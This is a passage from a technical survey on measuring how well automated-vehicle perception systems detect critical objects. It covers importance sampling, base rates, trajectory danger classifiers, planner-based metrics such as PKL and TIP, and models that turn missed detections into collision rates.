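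A simulator can produce thousands of critical scenarios without endangering anyone. But simulated images differ from real ones, so simulated pedestrians may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Simulated road users also behave only as their programmers expect. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour is so rare that even a small absolute error in its modelled probability could be fatal. Popov is most concerned about accidents that would happen on the road but not in the simulator, because their absence makes a vehicle look safer than it is.

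Staged tests use real sensors and real people, but usually very few runs, and people following a script vary less than people on a street. *ICanC* (2025) describes a system that recognises danger in the dark and turns on a light to help a car's camera. In the tests, a pedestrian started close to the car or far from it and walked towards it, away from it or across its path. The system recognised 72.7% of the runs that the researchers had classed as dangerous in advance, a rate they call acceptable. The published percentages match a test of 35 runs in which it recognised 8 of 11 dangerous ones, which would give a 95% interval of 39% to 94%.

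### Importance sampling

Engineers can include more critical scenarios in a test than occur on the road and correct for this afterwards. This method is called importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated miss probability is

p = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The ratio f/g gives less weight to scenarios that the test includes too often.

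Suppose engineers test the detector from the earlier example on 500 ordinary and 500 critical objects. It finds 499 and 300 of them, for a raw detection rate of 79.9%. Critical objects make up 1% of objects on the road and 50% in the test, so each gets a weight of 0.02. Each ordinary object gets a weight of 1.98. The weighted detection rate is

(499 × 1.98 + 300 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 99.4%

which is the overall rate from before. The critical rate now has a margin of about 4 points. A random sample of 1,000 objects would contain only about ten critical ones, with a margin of about 30 points.

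*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to simulated encounters with cars that change lanes. The correction is accurate only if the weights are, and calculating them requires knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road. The test must also be able to produce every scenario that can occur there, a condition that appears in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017). In theory, the best test draws only dangerous scenarios, in the proportions in which they occur, but setting it up requires already knowing which scenarios are dangerous.

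Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a good estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case with two separate regions of danger. Suppose a crash happens when a normally distributed traffic variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean or at least 3 below it. The true probability is about 1 in 720. A test that draws its values from around +4 will almost never produce one below −3, so it will estimate the probability at about 1 in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. The method is unbiased in theory because a very rare low value would carry an enormous weight, but in practice no such value turns up and the results look precise.

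Arief and colleagues propose using trial runs to learn a boundary that encloses all the dangerous scenarios, so that any error makes the estimated probability of danger too high. Their guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. This is reasonable for a car cutting in at shorter and shorter distances, but it may not hold for a detector, which can miss a pedestrian at one distance and detect the same pedestrian farther away.

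Importance sampling is also difficult to use for long and busy scenes. According to Liu and Feng, its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a scenario. Most tests that use it therefore cover short scenes with few road users.

### Recognising a critical scenario

A system that looks for critical scenarios in recordings faces the same rarity. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 is critical. The system recognises 95% of critical clips, and it has a false alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of ordinary clips. In a million clips, the result is:

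| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,000 | 950 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags are right, or about 4.5%. With a recognition rate r, a false alarm rate a and a share c of critical clips, the general formula is

share of flags that are right = r·c / (r·c + a·(1 − c))

Perfect recognition would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8%. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The system would be useless as a trigger for emergency braking, but it is still useful for choosing clips for people to review, since it cuts their work by 98% and keeps 95% of the critical clips.

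This problem doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of each kind of clip. Bhat and colleagues tested their models on 66 clips each of normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. The best model correctly labelled 70% of collisions, 92% of near-collisions and 97% of normal clips. These results imply that it flagged 127 of the 132 critical clips (collisions and near-collisions) as critical, along with 2 of the 66 normal clips, so 98% of its flags were right. If only 1 clip in 1,000 were critical, about 3% of its flags would be right. The 3% is a rough estimate, because two false alarms in 66 clips are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%.

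Normal driving is far more common on the road than in the researchers' original mix, where normal clips outnumber critical ones by about four to one. They write that this mix reflects real driving, but they cut the clips from about 10,000 videos that each contained a collision or near-collision. Many of the events are visible for less than half a second, and in the researchers' tests a model's accuracy rose from 41% at one frame per second to 76% at 30.

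The same calculation applies to the staged runs in *ICanC*, where 57% of the warnings were right. If the counts of 35 and 11 runs are correct, the system gave a false alarm in a quarter of the harmless runs. If one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, only 0.3% of its warnings would be right. A false alarm does little harm in this system because it only switches on a light.

Waymo's filter did much better. Reviewers agreed with 30% of its selection even though the scenarios were so rare, which implies that it wrongly selected only about 0.08% of ordinary driving. However, the reviewers looked only at the miles that the filter had selected, so its recognition rate is unknown. Xu and colleagues state that the scenarios make up less than 0.03% of driving, but the true share would be higher if the filter missed any, and about 0.06% if it recognised half of them. *Towards provable probabilistic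 safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also notes that rare and complex cases are hard to identify with both high recall and high precision.

### Selection by the detector's own output

Engineers often search recordings for critical scenarios by calculating time-to-collision, or another measure of danger, for every detected object. This search misses a scenario if the detector never detected the object that made it critical.

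Suppose each of the 100 critical objects in the first example is in a separate scenario. The detector finds 60 of them, so the search can flag at most those 60 scenarios. Within this selection, the critical detection rate is 100% instead of 60%. If the search also includes hard braking, which adds 10 of the other 40 scenarios, the measured rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. Collecting more recordings in the same way does not remove the error.

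*RAMS* has this problem while the vehicle is driving. It switches between smaller, faster versions of a detector and larger, more accurate ones. A safety rule makes it switch to a larger version, but only after the current version has detected a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers use the smallest version's detection rate of 24.2% to estimate that the rule applies in about 24% of the frames that contain a pedestrian or cyclist. However, that detection rate is per object, not per frame. The same test gives a frame miss rate of 55.3%, which suggests that the rule would apply in closer to 45% of these frames. In the rest, the system keeps using the small detector even though a larger one might have found the person.

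A search of recorded video can fail in the same way. *Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications* (2020) reports a near-crash in which the object detector missed a pedestrian who was entirely in the dark. The researchers knew about this near-crash because they had labelled all the near-crashes by hand.

*Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how circular selection can also affect the reference count. Two driving programs, LAV and TFuse, ran side by side for eight hours in six towns of the CARLA driving simulator. A third program compared their outputs and flagged three kinds of hazard. To check the third program, Selva Kumar watched the recordings and counted the hazards that appeared in the two driving programs' combined list of objects.

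| Hazard | In the combined list | Recognised | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle follows the car too closely | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| The car follows another vehicle too closely | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| The car's estimated position is inconsistent | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

Overall, the program recognised 104 of the 119 hazards that the two driving programs perceived, or 87%. The count includes 73 cases of another vehicle following too closely, but the simulator contained only 57, so at least 16 were not real. In some of them, the driving software had mistaken dustbins or a plant pot on the pavement for moving objects. The count leaves out hazards that neither driving program perceived. In one town, both missed a bicycle. In another, the software reported an object ahead as a vehicle only after the car had hit it.

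### Evidence from outside the detector

Some signals of danger do not depend on the detector, such as hard braking by a human driver, a driver taking over control, or the shock of an impact. They reveal a miss only if somebody reacted or there was a collision. A car that passes within centimetres of an undetected cyclist may produce none of these signals.

A second sensor or detector can reveal a miss by disagreeing with the first. In Selva Kumar's test, a difference in the number of reported objects drew attention to three vehicles that LAV had found and TFuse had not. Both programs missed the bicycle, so it produced no disagreement. The RAMS paper suggests running a separate fast classifier for pedestrians and cyclists alongside the small detector, which would help to the extent that it finds people the detector misses.

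Annotators, or larger and slower models, can also relabel a recording afterwards, when they can see what happened next. A pedestrian who is barely visible at 40 m may be obvious at 10 m, and an annotator can then trace the same person back through the earlier frames. Waymo's labellers watch a whole clip before they choose the moment when the critical event becomes apparent.

Relabelling helps only with recordings that somebody looks at, so the annotators also need to check a random sample of those the search did not flag. In the example with a million clips, about 979,000 are unflagged. If annotators check 10,000 of these at random and find no critical ones, then by the rule of three up to 0.03% of the unflagged clips, or about 294, could be critical. The recognition rate could then be as low as 950 out of 1,244, or 76%. Checking 100,000 clips and finding none would raise this lower limit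 to 97%, but if the system really misses 50 clips, a sample of that size would probably contain a few of them.

Accident records are independent of the car's perception because other people collect them. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to turn crash reports into simulated test scenarios. Of the scenarios it generated, 88.1% were critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for the baseline methods. This shows that the method produces dangerous scenarios efficiently, but not that it produces them in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Crash reports also omit near misses, and most describe the mistakes of human drivers. Arief and colleagues make the same criticism of test programmes based on crash databases. A detector may miss a pedestrian carrying a large mirror whom a human driver sees easily, so old crash reports would give little warning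 of the danger.

### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

Engineers collect known critical scenarios in catalogues and test vehicles on them. These tests measure the critical detection rate only for the scenarios in the catalogue. Suppose a catalogue covers 95% of the critical encounters on the road, and the detector finds 99% of the objects in that part. The rate for all critical encounters then lies between 94% and 99%, depending on how many objects the detector finds in the other 5%. If the share covered is unknown, the test gives no useful lower limit on this rate.

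Popov doubts that tests on difficult scenarios can support a claim about overall safety. The approach assumes that a vehicle that passes these tests needs no testing on easy scenarios, and that engineers have identified the difficult ones, although they may overlook some. Popov suggests combining scenario tests in simulators and on proving grounds with ordinary road driving, but knows of no established way to weigh the three kinds of evidence together.

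Statisticians can estimate how much a catalogue leaves out if its scenarios come from a random sample of driving. The probability that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters, a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 10,000 critical encounters include 200 types that occurred only once, about 2% of future encounters will be of a new type. The rule does not work for a catalogue that experts compiled from memory or from crash reports. It also requires someone to notice each critical encounter, even when the detector found nothing.

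He and colleagues would instead set a limit on the failure rate over the whole distribution of scenarios and prove statistically that the system stays below it. A random sample from that distribution includes unlisted scenarios in proportion to how often they occur. But when failures are rare, the proof requires the enormous number of samples that led engineers to use catalogues in the first place.

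## Classifying trajectories as dangerous

Whether a scenario is critical depends on where the people and vehicles in it are about to go. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each position. A car's software predicts a trajectory for every other road user it has detected, and its planner chooses one for the car itself.

A predicted trajectory is dangerous if the road user, by following it, would collide with the car or come closer than a set margin within a set time, called the horizon. A planned trajectory is dangerous if the car, by following it, would collide with or come too close to the objects that are really there. These include objects that the detector missed, so the car's own software cannot fully check its plan. Both definitions use the same test:

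minimum distance between the two paths at the same moment, from now until T < m

where T is the horizon and m is the margin.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A pedestrian 40 m ahead and 4 m to the side walks towards the middle of the car's path at 1.4 m/s. The car arrives after 2.88 seconds, by which time the pedestrian has walked 4.03 m and is directly in front of it. This trajectory is dangerous with a margin of 1.5 m and a horizon of three seconds. If the horizon is only one second, the trajectory doesn't count as dangerous until the car is about 15 m away, when stopping in time requires immediate braking at more than 6 m/s². A longer horizon gives an earlier warning but relies on a forecast that is more likely to be wrong.

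### Scoring a warning when somebody braked

Researchers can check a classifier's warnings against a recording of where everyone went. This is easy if a crash followed the warning, or if the pedestrian turned away and nobody had to react. If the driver braked and stopped 3 m short of the pedestrian, it is unclear whether the warning was correct. A label based only on collisions counts it as a false alarm. If drivers brake in time in 95 of 100 dangerous approaches, a classifier that flags all 100 has a measured precision of 5%. A warning system that drivers obey will look worse than one they ignore, because braking prevents the collisions that would have confirmed the warnings.

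Researchers could instead ask what would have happened if nobody had reacted. The recording doesn't show this, so they have to make an assumption, for example that the car would have kept its speed. Time-to-collision (TTC) is calculated using the same assumption, which is partly why it would score well.

In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) use recordings to answer a narrower question. For each moment before a crash, they calculate whether the car could still have avoided it, given what the other vehicles went on to do. They search for an evasive path over the next two seconds, within the limits of tyre grip. If there is none, the collision is unavoidable, and a good classifier should have given a warning by then.

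Assigning this label doesn't require an expert to judge what looks dangerous, but it requires assuming that the other vehicles would have done the same whatever the car did. The basic calculation also allows the car to leave the road, so the results may include escapes that a real driver would not have. Yan and colleagues exclude near-misses because near-misses are hard to define objectively. Every alarm on a trip without a crash therefore counts as false, including an alarm before an emergency stop that prevented one.

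### Three classifiers compared

Yan and colleagues used this label to compare three classifiers, which differ mainly in how they expect people to behave:

- TTC assumes that the car and the vehicle ahead in its lane keep their speeds. The alarm threshold is one second.
- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), from a German research project, assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction, and calculates the car's best evasive path. It raises the alarm if that path needs an acceleration of 8 m/s² or more.
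- MPrISM, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, assumes that one other vehicle does its worst to hit the car while the car does its best to escape. It raises the alarm if they would still collide within one second.

The test data were 5,050 simulated trips of 400 m on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. The researchers also applied the classifiers to a real crash that a roadside camera system had recorded at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The table shows this crash and four of the simulated trips.

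| Situation | Crash | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car overtakes another | No | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another vehicle moves into the next lane | No | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another vehicle cuts in | Yes | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Both move into the same lane | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout without yielding | Yes | Missed | Alarm | Alarm |

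TTC missed all three crashes because it applies only to a vehicle already ahead in the same lane. PCM missed the vehicle that cut in because it assumed a gentler manoeuvre. At the roundabout, PCM gave a warning 0.5 seconds before the crash became unavoidable, and MPrISM gave one 0.7 seconds before.

MPrISM made some of its errors because it counts a collision whenever the centres of two vehicles are less than 4 m apart. This rule misses a crash in which two cars 5 m long touch end to end, since their centres are 5 m apart. It also wrongly counts a collision when two cars 2 m wide drive side by side with their centres 3 m apart. A larger threshold catches more crashes but causes more false alarms.

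MPrISM had the highest recall over all trips and a range of alarm thresholds, but its precision was generally lower than that of PCM and TTC. PCM had higher recall than TTC at similar precision. The researchers suggest MPrISM for a safety guard inside the vehicle, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and PCM for judging a vehicle's driving in road tests.

They then required the alarm to come 0.5 or 1 second before the crash became unavoidable, which is closer to what a driver needs. Recall generally fell, but MPrISM's precision rose, which suggests that some of its apparent false alarms had been early rather than false.

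The ranking is plausible because it follows from the assumptions, but the size of the differences is uncertain. Successive moments before one crash are not independent, so the recall figures are effectively based on 50 crashes. A classifier that caught 45 of them would have a 95% interval for recall of 78% to 97%. The data also contain a crash every 40 km, so precision in real traffic would be far lower. NHTSA, which developed MPrISM, funded the comparison.

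All three classifiers received the true position and speed of every vehicle, so the results measure how well each classifier judges vehicles when detection is perfect. The team's conference paper, *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues), lists the use of true positions and speeds as a limitation.

### Predicting safety directly from images

A newer approach needs no list of objects. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe a set number of frames later. Unlike the models that Bhat and colleagues trained to sort dashcam clips, theirs must predict the outcome before the event.

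Some of their networks make a prediction directly from images. Others use an encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster to predict that list for later frames, and an evaluator to classify the forecast as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested both designs on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and camera-driven model cars that had to stay in their lane.

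They also calibrated the predictions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed safety. The figures are for the simplest direct network on the racing car.

| Frames ahead | Unsafe moments predicted as safe | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27% | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 120 | 39% | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| 180 | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |

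After calibration, the probabilities are almost as accurate for 180 frames ahead as for 60, yet at 180 frames the network classifies more than half of the unsafe moments as safe. These results are compatible. If a network gives 100 moments an 80% chance of safety and 80 of them are safe, it is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that treats everything above 50% as safe misses all 20 unsafe moments. Mao and colleagues conclude that a probability is a more suitable output than a yes-or-no label when the future is this uncertain.

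They also calculate an upper bound on the calibration error using conformal prediction. They sort the predictions into groups of equal size, draw many random samples from each group, and take the error that 95% of the samples stay below. In the tests, the bounds held for 96% to 99% of the errors. For the racing car, the average bound was 0.09, so when the predicted safety is 95%, the true chance of staying safe could be 86%, or about one failure in seven. The guarantee applies to the average of a group, not to a single drive, and only if new images come from the same distribution as the old ones.

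Forecast images often look different from real ones, which makes the evaluator less accurate. On 500 forecast images of the racing car, it classified 53% of the unsafe ones as safe. The researchers then adjusted the evaluator to each image so that its outputs were consistent across several altered copies, and the share fell to 7%. For the cart, the share fell only from 22% to 17%.

None of these tests involved road traffic. The researchers chose them because real driving data contain too few unsafe outcomes. Without a list of objects, an engineer also cannot compute a detection rate or identify which object caused a low predicted safety.

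### From detection to a correct warning

Most automated vehicles use a list of objects, so the classifier depends on the detector and the tracker. The classifier has no trajectory to classify if an object is missed, and an error in a detected object's speed gives it the wrong trajectory, which can make a dangerous path look safe.

In the example of the pedestrian 40 m ahead, suppose the tracker estimates a speed of 0.7 m/s instead of 1.4. The software then predicts that the pedestrian will be 2 m short of the middle of the car's path when the car arrives. If the estimate is 2.1 m/s, it predicts that the pedestrian will be 2 m past the middle. Both positions are outside the margin, so an error of 0.7 m/s in either direction makes the software classify a dangerous trajectory as safe. With the speed error of 0.4 m/s from the earlier example of positions one second apart, about one estimate in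 ten is off by at least 0.7 m/s. In the Tempe crash, the system had detected the woman but kept discarding her track, including the record of her movement towards the car's lane.

The chance of a correct warning in a dangerous encounter is the product of three rates:

P(correct warning) = P(detected) · P(tracked, if detected) · P(judged dangerous, if tracked)

If the detector, tracker and classifier have success rates of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, the system correctly identifies about 84% of dangerous encounters. Of 1,000 such encounters, the detector misses 50, the tracker loses 19 of the remaining 950, and the classifier misjudges 93 of the remaining 931. A perfect classifier would raise the overall rate to 93%, compared with 88% for a perfect detector.

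The multiplication is exact only if each rate applies to the encounters that passed the previous step, so the 0.90 must come from a test with the tracker's real output. If the classifier scored 90% with perfect trajectories but reaches only 75% with the tracker's noisy ones, the result is 70%. Dependence can also raise the result. If people who are hard to detect are also hard to judge, the classifier does better on the detected ones than on all of them. If engineers know only how each part performs on all 1,000 encounters, given perfect input, the share that would pass all three steps could be anywhere from 83% to 90%.

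All three rates must also be measured on dangerous encounters. A detector that finds 95% of all objects may find only 60% of those in critical scenarios, and the product of the three rates is then 53%. Each rate must count only results produced by a deadline, because a track that starts half a second before impact is useless.

### Comparing plans instead of objects

Another approach is to examine how the detector's errors affect the planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measures how much the plans differ. The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million car trajectories from nuScenes. It assigns a probability to each possible position of the car at each of several future moments.

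The measure is called planning KL divergence (PKL), after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If P is the distribution with the true objects and Q the one with the detector's output, the divergence at one moment is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all positions x. PKL adds these values over the future moments. It is zero if the detector's errors change nothing, and it has no upper limit.

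Suppose there are only two possible positions, before a crosswalk and beyond it. With the true objects, which include a pedestrian, the planner gives a 90% chance to stopping before the crosswalk. The detector misses the pedestrian, and the chance falls to 10%. The divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

Now suppose the crosswalk is empty but the detector reports a pedestrian. The chance of stopping rises from 10% to 90%, and the divergence is again 1.76. PKL therefore gives an unnecessary stop the same score as driving at a pedestrian.

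*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with the object criticality model, the set of weights used in safety-weighted recall. It scored one lidar detector on randomly chosen moments from nuScenes, counting only cars. It then repeated this after deleting some correct detections of nearby cars, and again after adding phantom cars. The table shows the rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if they rank all moments in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

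| Detections | All moments | Moments with at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| As the detector reported them | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Nearby cars deleted | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Phantom cars added | 0.25 | 0.20 |

PKL was more sensitive to phantom cars, while the criticality model was more sensitive to deleted ones. In one scene, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while two other cars pass in front of it. Deleting the nearest car from the detector's output lowered safety-weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720. But PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, because the plan made without that car happened to be closer to the plan made with perfect information.

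Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both measures indicate safety and that engineers should use them together. The low correlations show that the measures are not interchangeable, but it is unclear which is more accurate because the researchers did not check whether any of the plans would have led to a collision. Two of the three researchers had also developed the criticality model.

### Filtering objects before planning

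If some objects matter more than others, the car could take that into account while driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, calculated the criticality of each detected object and removed those below a threshold before passing the list to the planner. They report that this filtering reduces the likelihood of dangerous trajectories.

Their measurements do not establish this. They used PKL on ten nuScenes scenes, and they note that PKL does not show whether a trajectory is safe. With the lidar detector REG, filtering lowered the median PKL from 22.7 to 9.0 and the mean from 79.0 to 43.8, so the plans moved much closer to those made with perfect information. With the camera detector FCOS3D, the mean barely changed, from 4.10 to 4.08. The researchers also picked the thresholds that gave the lowest PKL on the same ten scenes, which favours filtering.

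The only evidence on safety is one example from a second method, which keeps every high-criticality object even if the detector has little confidence in it. REG had found a bus but scored it below the confidence threshold of 0.55, so the planner never received it. The second method kept the bus, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one. Over all ten scenes, however, this method raised the mean PKL to at least 81.4 because it also kept many objects that did not exist.

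Ceccarelli and Montecchi extended the test to six detectors in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*. Filtering clearly lowered the mean and median PKL for three of them, which all started with very high values. It made little difference for the other three, and in some cases the worst single result became worse. A combined rule, which requires more confidence for less critical objects, did better in 28 of 36 comparisons. With the best settings for REG, an object needed a confidence of 0.58 if its criticality was above 0.95, and 0.975 otherwise. The planner therefore received few objects other than the most critical ones.

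Filtering turns every real object it removes into a miss, and the criticality formula determines which objects it removes. REG with simple filtering had its best mean with a distance limit of 5 m. As with the 10 m limit discussed earlier, a car ahead that is beyond the limit and not getting closer has a criticality of zero, so the filter would remove it.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi propose a more direct test for future work, which would check whether the most probable planned path for the next four seconds overlaps the true position of any vehicle. This test applies the definition of a dangerous planned trajectory with a margin of zero. They note that an overlap would not always mean real danger, because the car replans many times within four seconds.

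### Does the result hold for another planner?

PKL measures only how far the plan changes, which can be misleading. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a traffic cone. A phantom cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while a small change of path may be enough to hit a real cone. The paper's measure, TIP, uses the values a planner assigns to its options.

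Suppose a planner assigns −10 to hitting a cone, −5 to braking hard and 0 to driving on freely. The cone is at the roadside, so driving on scores 5 points higher than braking. If the detector wrongly places the cone in the car's path, driving on scores 5 points lower than braking. The error shifts the comparison by −10 points. TIP calculates this shift for every alternative path the planner considers and reports the worst shift.

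Li and Yang, of the driverless-car company QCraft, asked ten drivers to judge which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenes that TIP and another measure ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP in 61% of the pairs where its ranking differed from PKL's, and in 82% of those where it differed from the nuScenes Detection Score's. The choice of measure also affected when to stop training a detector. Over 15 rounds of training, the nuScenes score tended to keep rising, while PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh.

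A common objection to all such measures is that their results hold for only one planner. Li and Yang's test supports this objection. They removed a stationary obstacle from the list of objects detected by a car travelling at 14 m/s. For a car that brakes gently and needs about 30 m to stop, missing the obstacle was worst at 30 m, because the car would have hit a closer obstacle even if it had detected it. A car that brakes harder can stop in about 20 m, so if it misses the obstacle at 30 m, it can still stop if it detects the obstacle a little later.

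Li and Yang reply that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, but that engineers must first verify the planner and compare only scores computed with the same one. This reply works for a company choosing a detector for its own cars, where the difference between gentle and hard braking is real and the score should reflect it. It does not help with a public ranking of detectors, because each car maker uses a different planner. A company would also have to recalculate its scores every time it changed its planner.

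Verifying the planner matters because these measures use the plan it makes with perfect information as the standard. In the simulator tests described earlier, Apollo failed when there was a standing pedestrian, even with perfect information. With that planner, a perfect detector would get the best possible PKL, but the car would still be unsafe.

Tests in which the car drives avoid this problem, though they too depend on the planner. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score correlated more closely with driving performance than average precision did, and the paper advises against relying on planner-based measures alone. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) attacked two camera-based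 detectors with manipulated images and found that the loss of precision did not match the loss of driving safety.

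## From missed objects to collisions per hour

Engineers usually state a vehicle's safety target as collisions per hour. To compare a detector with such a target, they need to know how often it makes errors that matter for safety, and how often the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply these two numbers in *MTBF Model for AVs*, where MTBF stands for mean time between failures and a failure is a collision.

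### Severe errors and dangerous situations

A perception error can make a situation look more dangerous than it is, like a false alarm, or less dangerous, like a miss. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant if it changes the planner's decision about an emergency manoeuvre, so that the car brakes hard for no reason or fails to brake when it must. When one car follows another, an error is safety-relevant if the true distance is below the safe following distance from the RSS rules but the perceived distance is above it. A missed car counts as infinitely far away.

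A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries. The researchers assume such injuries when the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h at impact.

Even a severe miss does no harm if the car ahead is pulling away. A dangerous situation is therefore one in which the error will cause a collision. If severe errors occur λₚ times per hour, and each has a probability p of falling in a dangerous situation, the collision rate is

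λ = λₚ · p

and the mean time between collisions is 1/λ. The formula assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Both factors can change with speed, so the full model calculates the product for each speed range, weights it by the share of driving time in that range, and adds the results.

### A target for German motorways

The worked example covers a car following another on a German motorway. Oboril and colleagues count only misses and leave out false alarms, which rarely cause severe collisions there. At 130 km/h, a false alarm lasting one second can cause one only if the car behind is less than 20 m away.

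The traffic data come from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counts as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the time-to-collision is below five seconds. The calculation allows the rear car to accelerate at 2 m/s², so a car 20 m behind another at the same speed is in a dangerous situation.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
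|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | – | 0.199 |

A car is therefore in a dangerous situation about 20% of the time. (The paper gives the total as 0.176 in one place, but its results use 0.199.) The middle speed range contributes more to this total than the slowest range because cars spend most of their time in it. The researchers instead name the slowest range, which has the highest probability of a dangerous situation, as the main source of collisions.

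Human drivers had 19,980 severe accidents on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion km. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one every 130,000 hours, which the researchers round to 100,000. If the miss rate is the same at all speeds, a detector that matches this may have

λₚ = 10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

severe misses per hour, or one in 20,000 hours. For a car ten times as safe as a human driver, the limit is one in 200,000 hours.

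The model only slightly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing directly that a car has at most one severe crash in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without one. Showing that its detector stays within the limit takes 60,000 hours without a severe miss. The practical advantage is that engineers can look for misses in recordings without putting anyone at risk, but somebody has to label them.

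### Three misses in 1.4 hours

The same formula converts a measured miss rate into a collision rate. Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar detector with a detection rate of about 90%, on 1.4 hours of driving from the Lyft dataset. The recordings lack detailed object speeds, so the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is stationary and the car is driving at the speed limit. Under this assumption, they found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total.

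The paper counts every frame as a separate error. That gives 17 / 1.4 = 12.1 errors per hour, which the paper misprints as "per second". Multiplying by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, or about one every 0.4 hours.

This method treats a miss that lasts six frames as six chances to crash. Counting the three separate misses gives 2.1 misses per hour and a collision about every 2.3 hours. The second count fits the formula better, because one long miss can cause only one collision, but it gives a miss of a fifth of a second the same weight as one of two seconds. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long errors last, and they plan to add duration.

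The estimate also rests on only three events. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the time between collisions could be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 hours. Even 11 hours is only about 1/9,000 of the human figure, so this detector alone is clearly not good enough. The researchers expect a real vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from the number of misses. The Lyft recordings are not from motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. The distribution of speeds in HighD still changed considerably with each added recording. HighD also shows human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer following distance would be in dangerous situations less often.

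This calculation does not use the 90% detection rate. Another detector with the same rate could have no severe misses or thirty in the same 1.4 hours.

### How often a miss ends in a crash

The model assumes that every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, but the detector may find the object in time, or the danger may pass. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The car treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the gap to the vehicle ahead fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

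*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) follows each hazard from its start. The car either detects it at once or overlooks it at first. An overlooked hazard can pass by itself, cause an accident, or be detected late, which may still end in an accident. In the HighD data used for speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average, with 18 seconds between hazards. The car therefore faces a hazard about 19% of the time, close to the 17.6% for this speed range in the table above.

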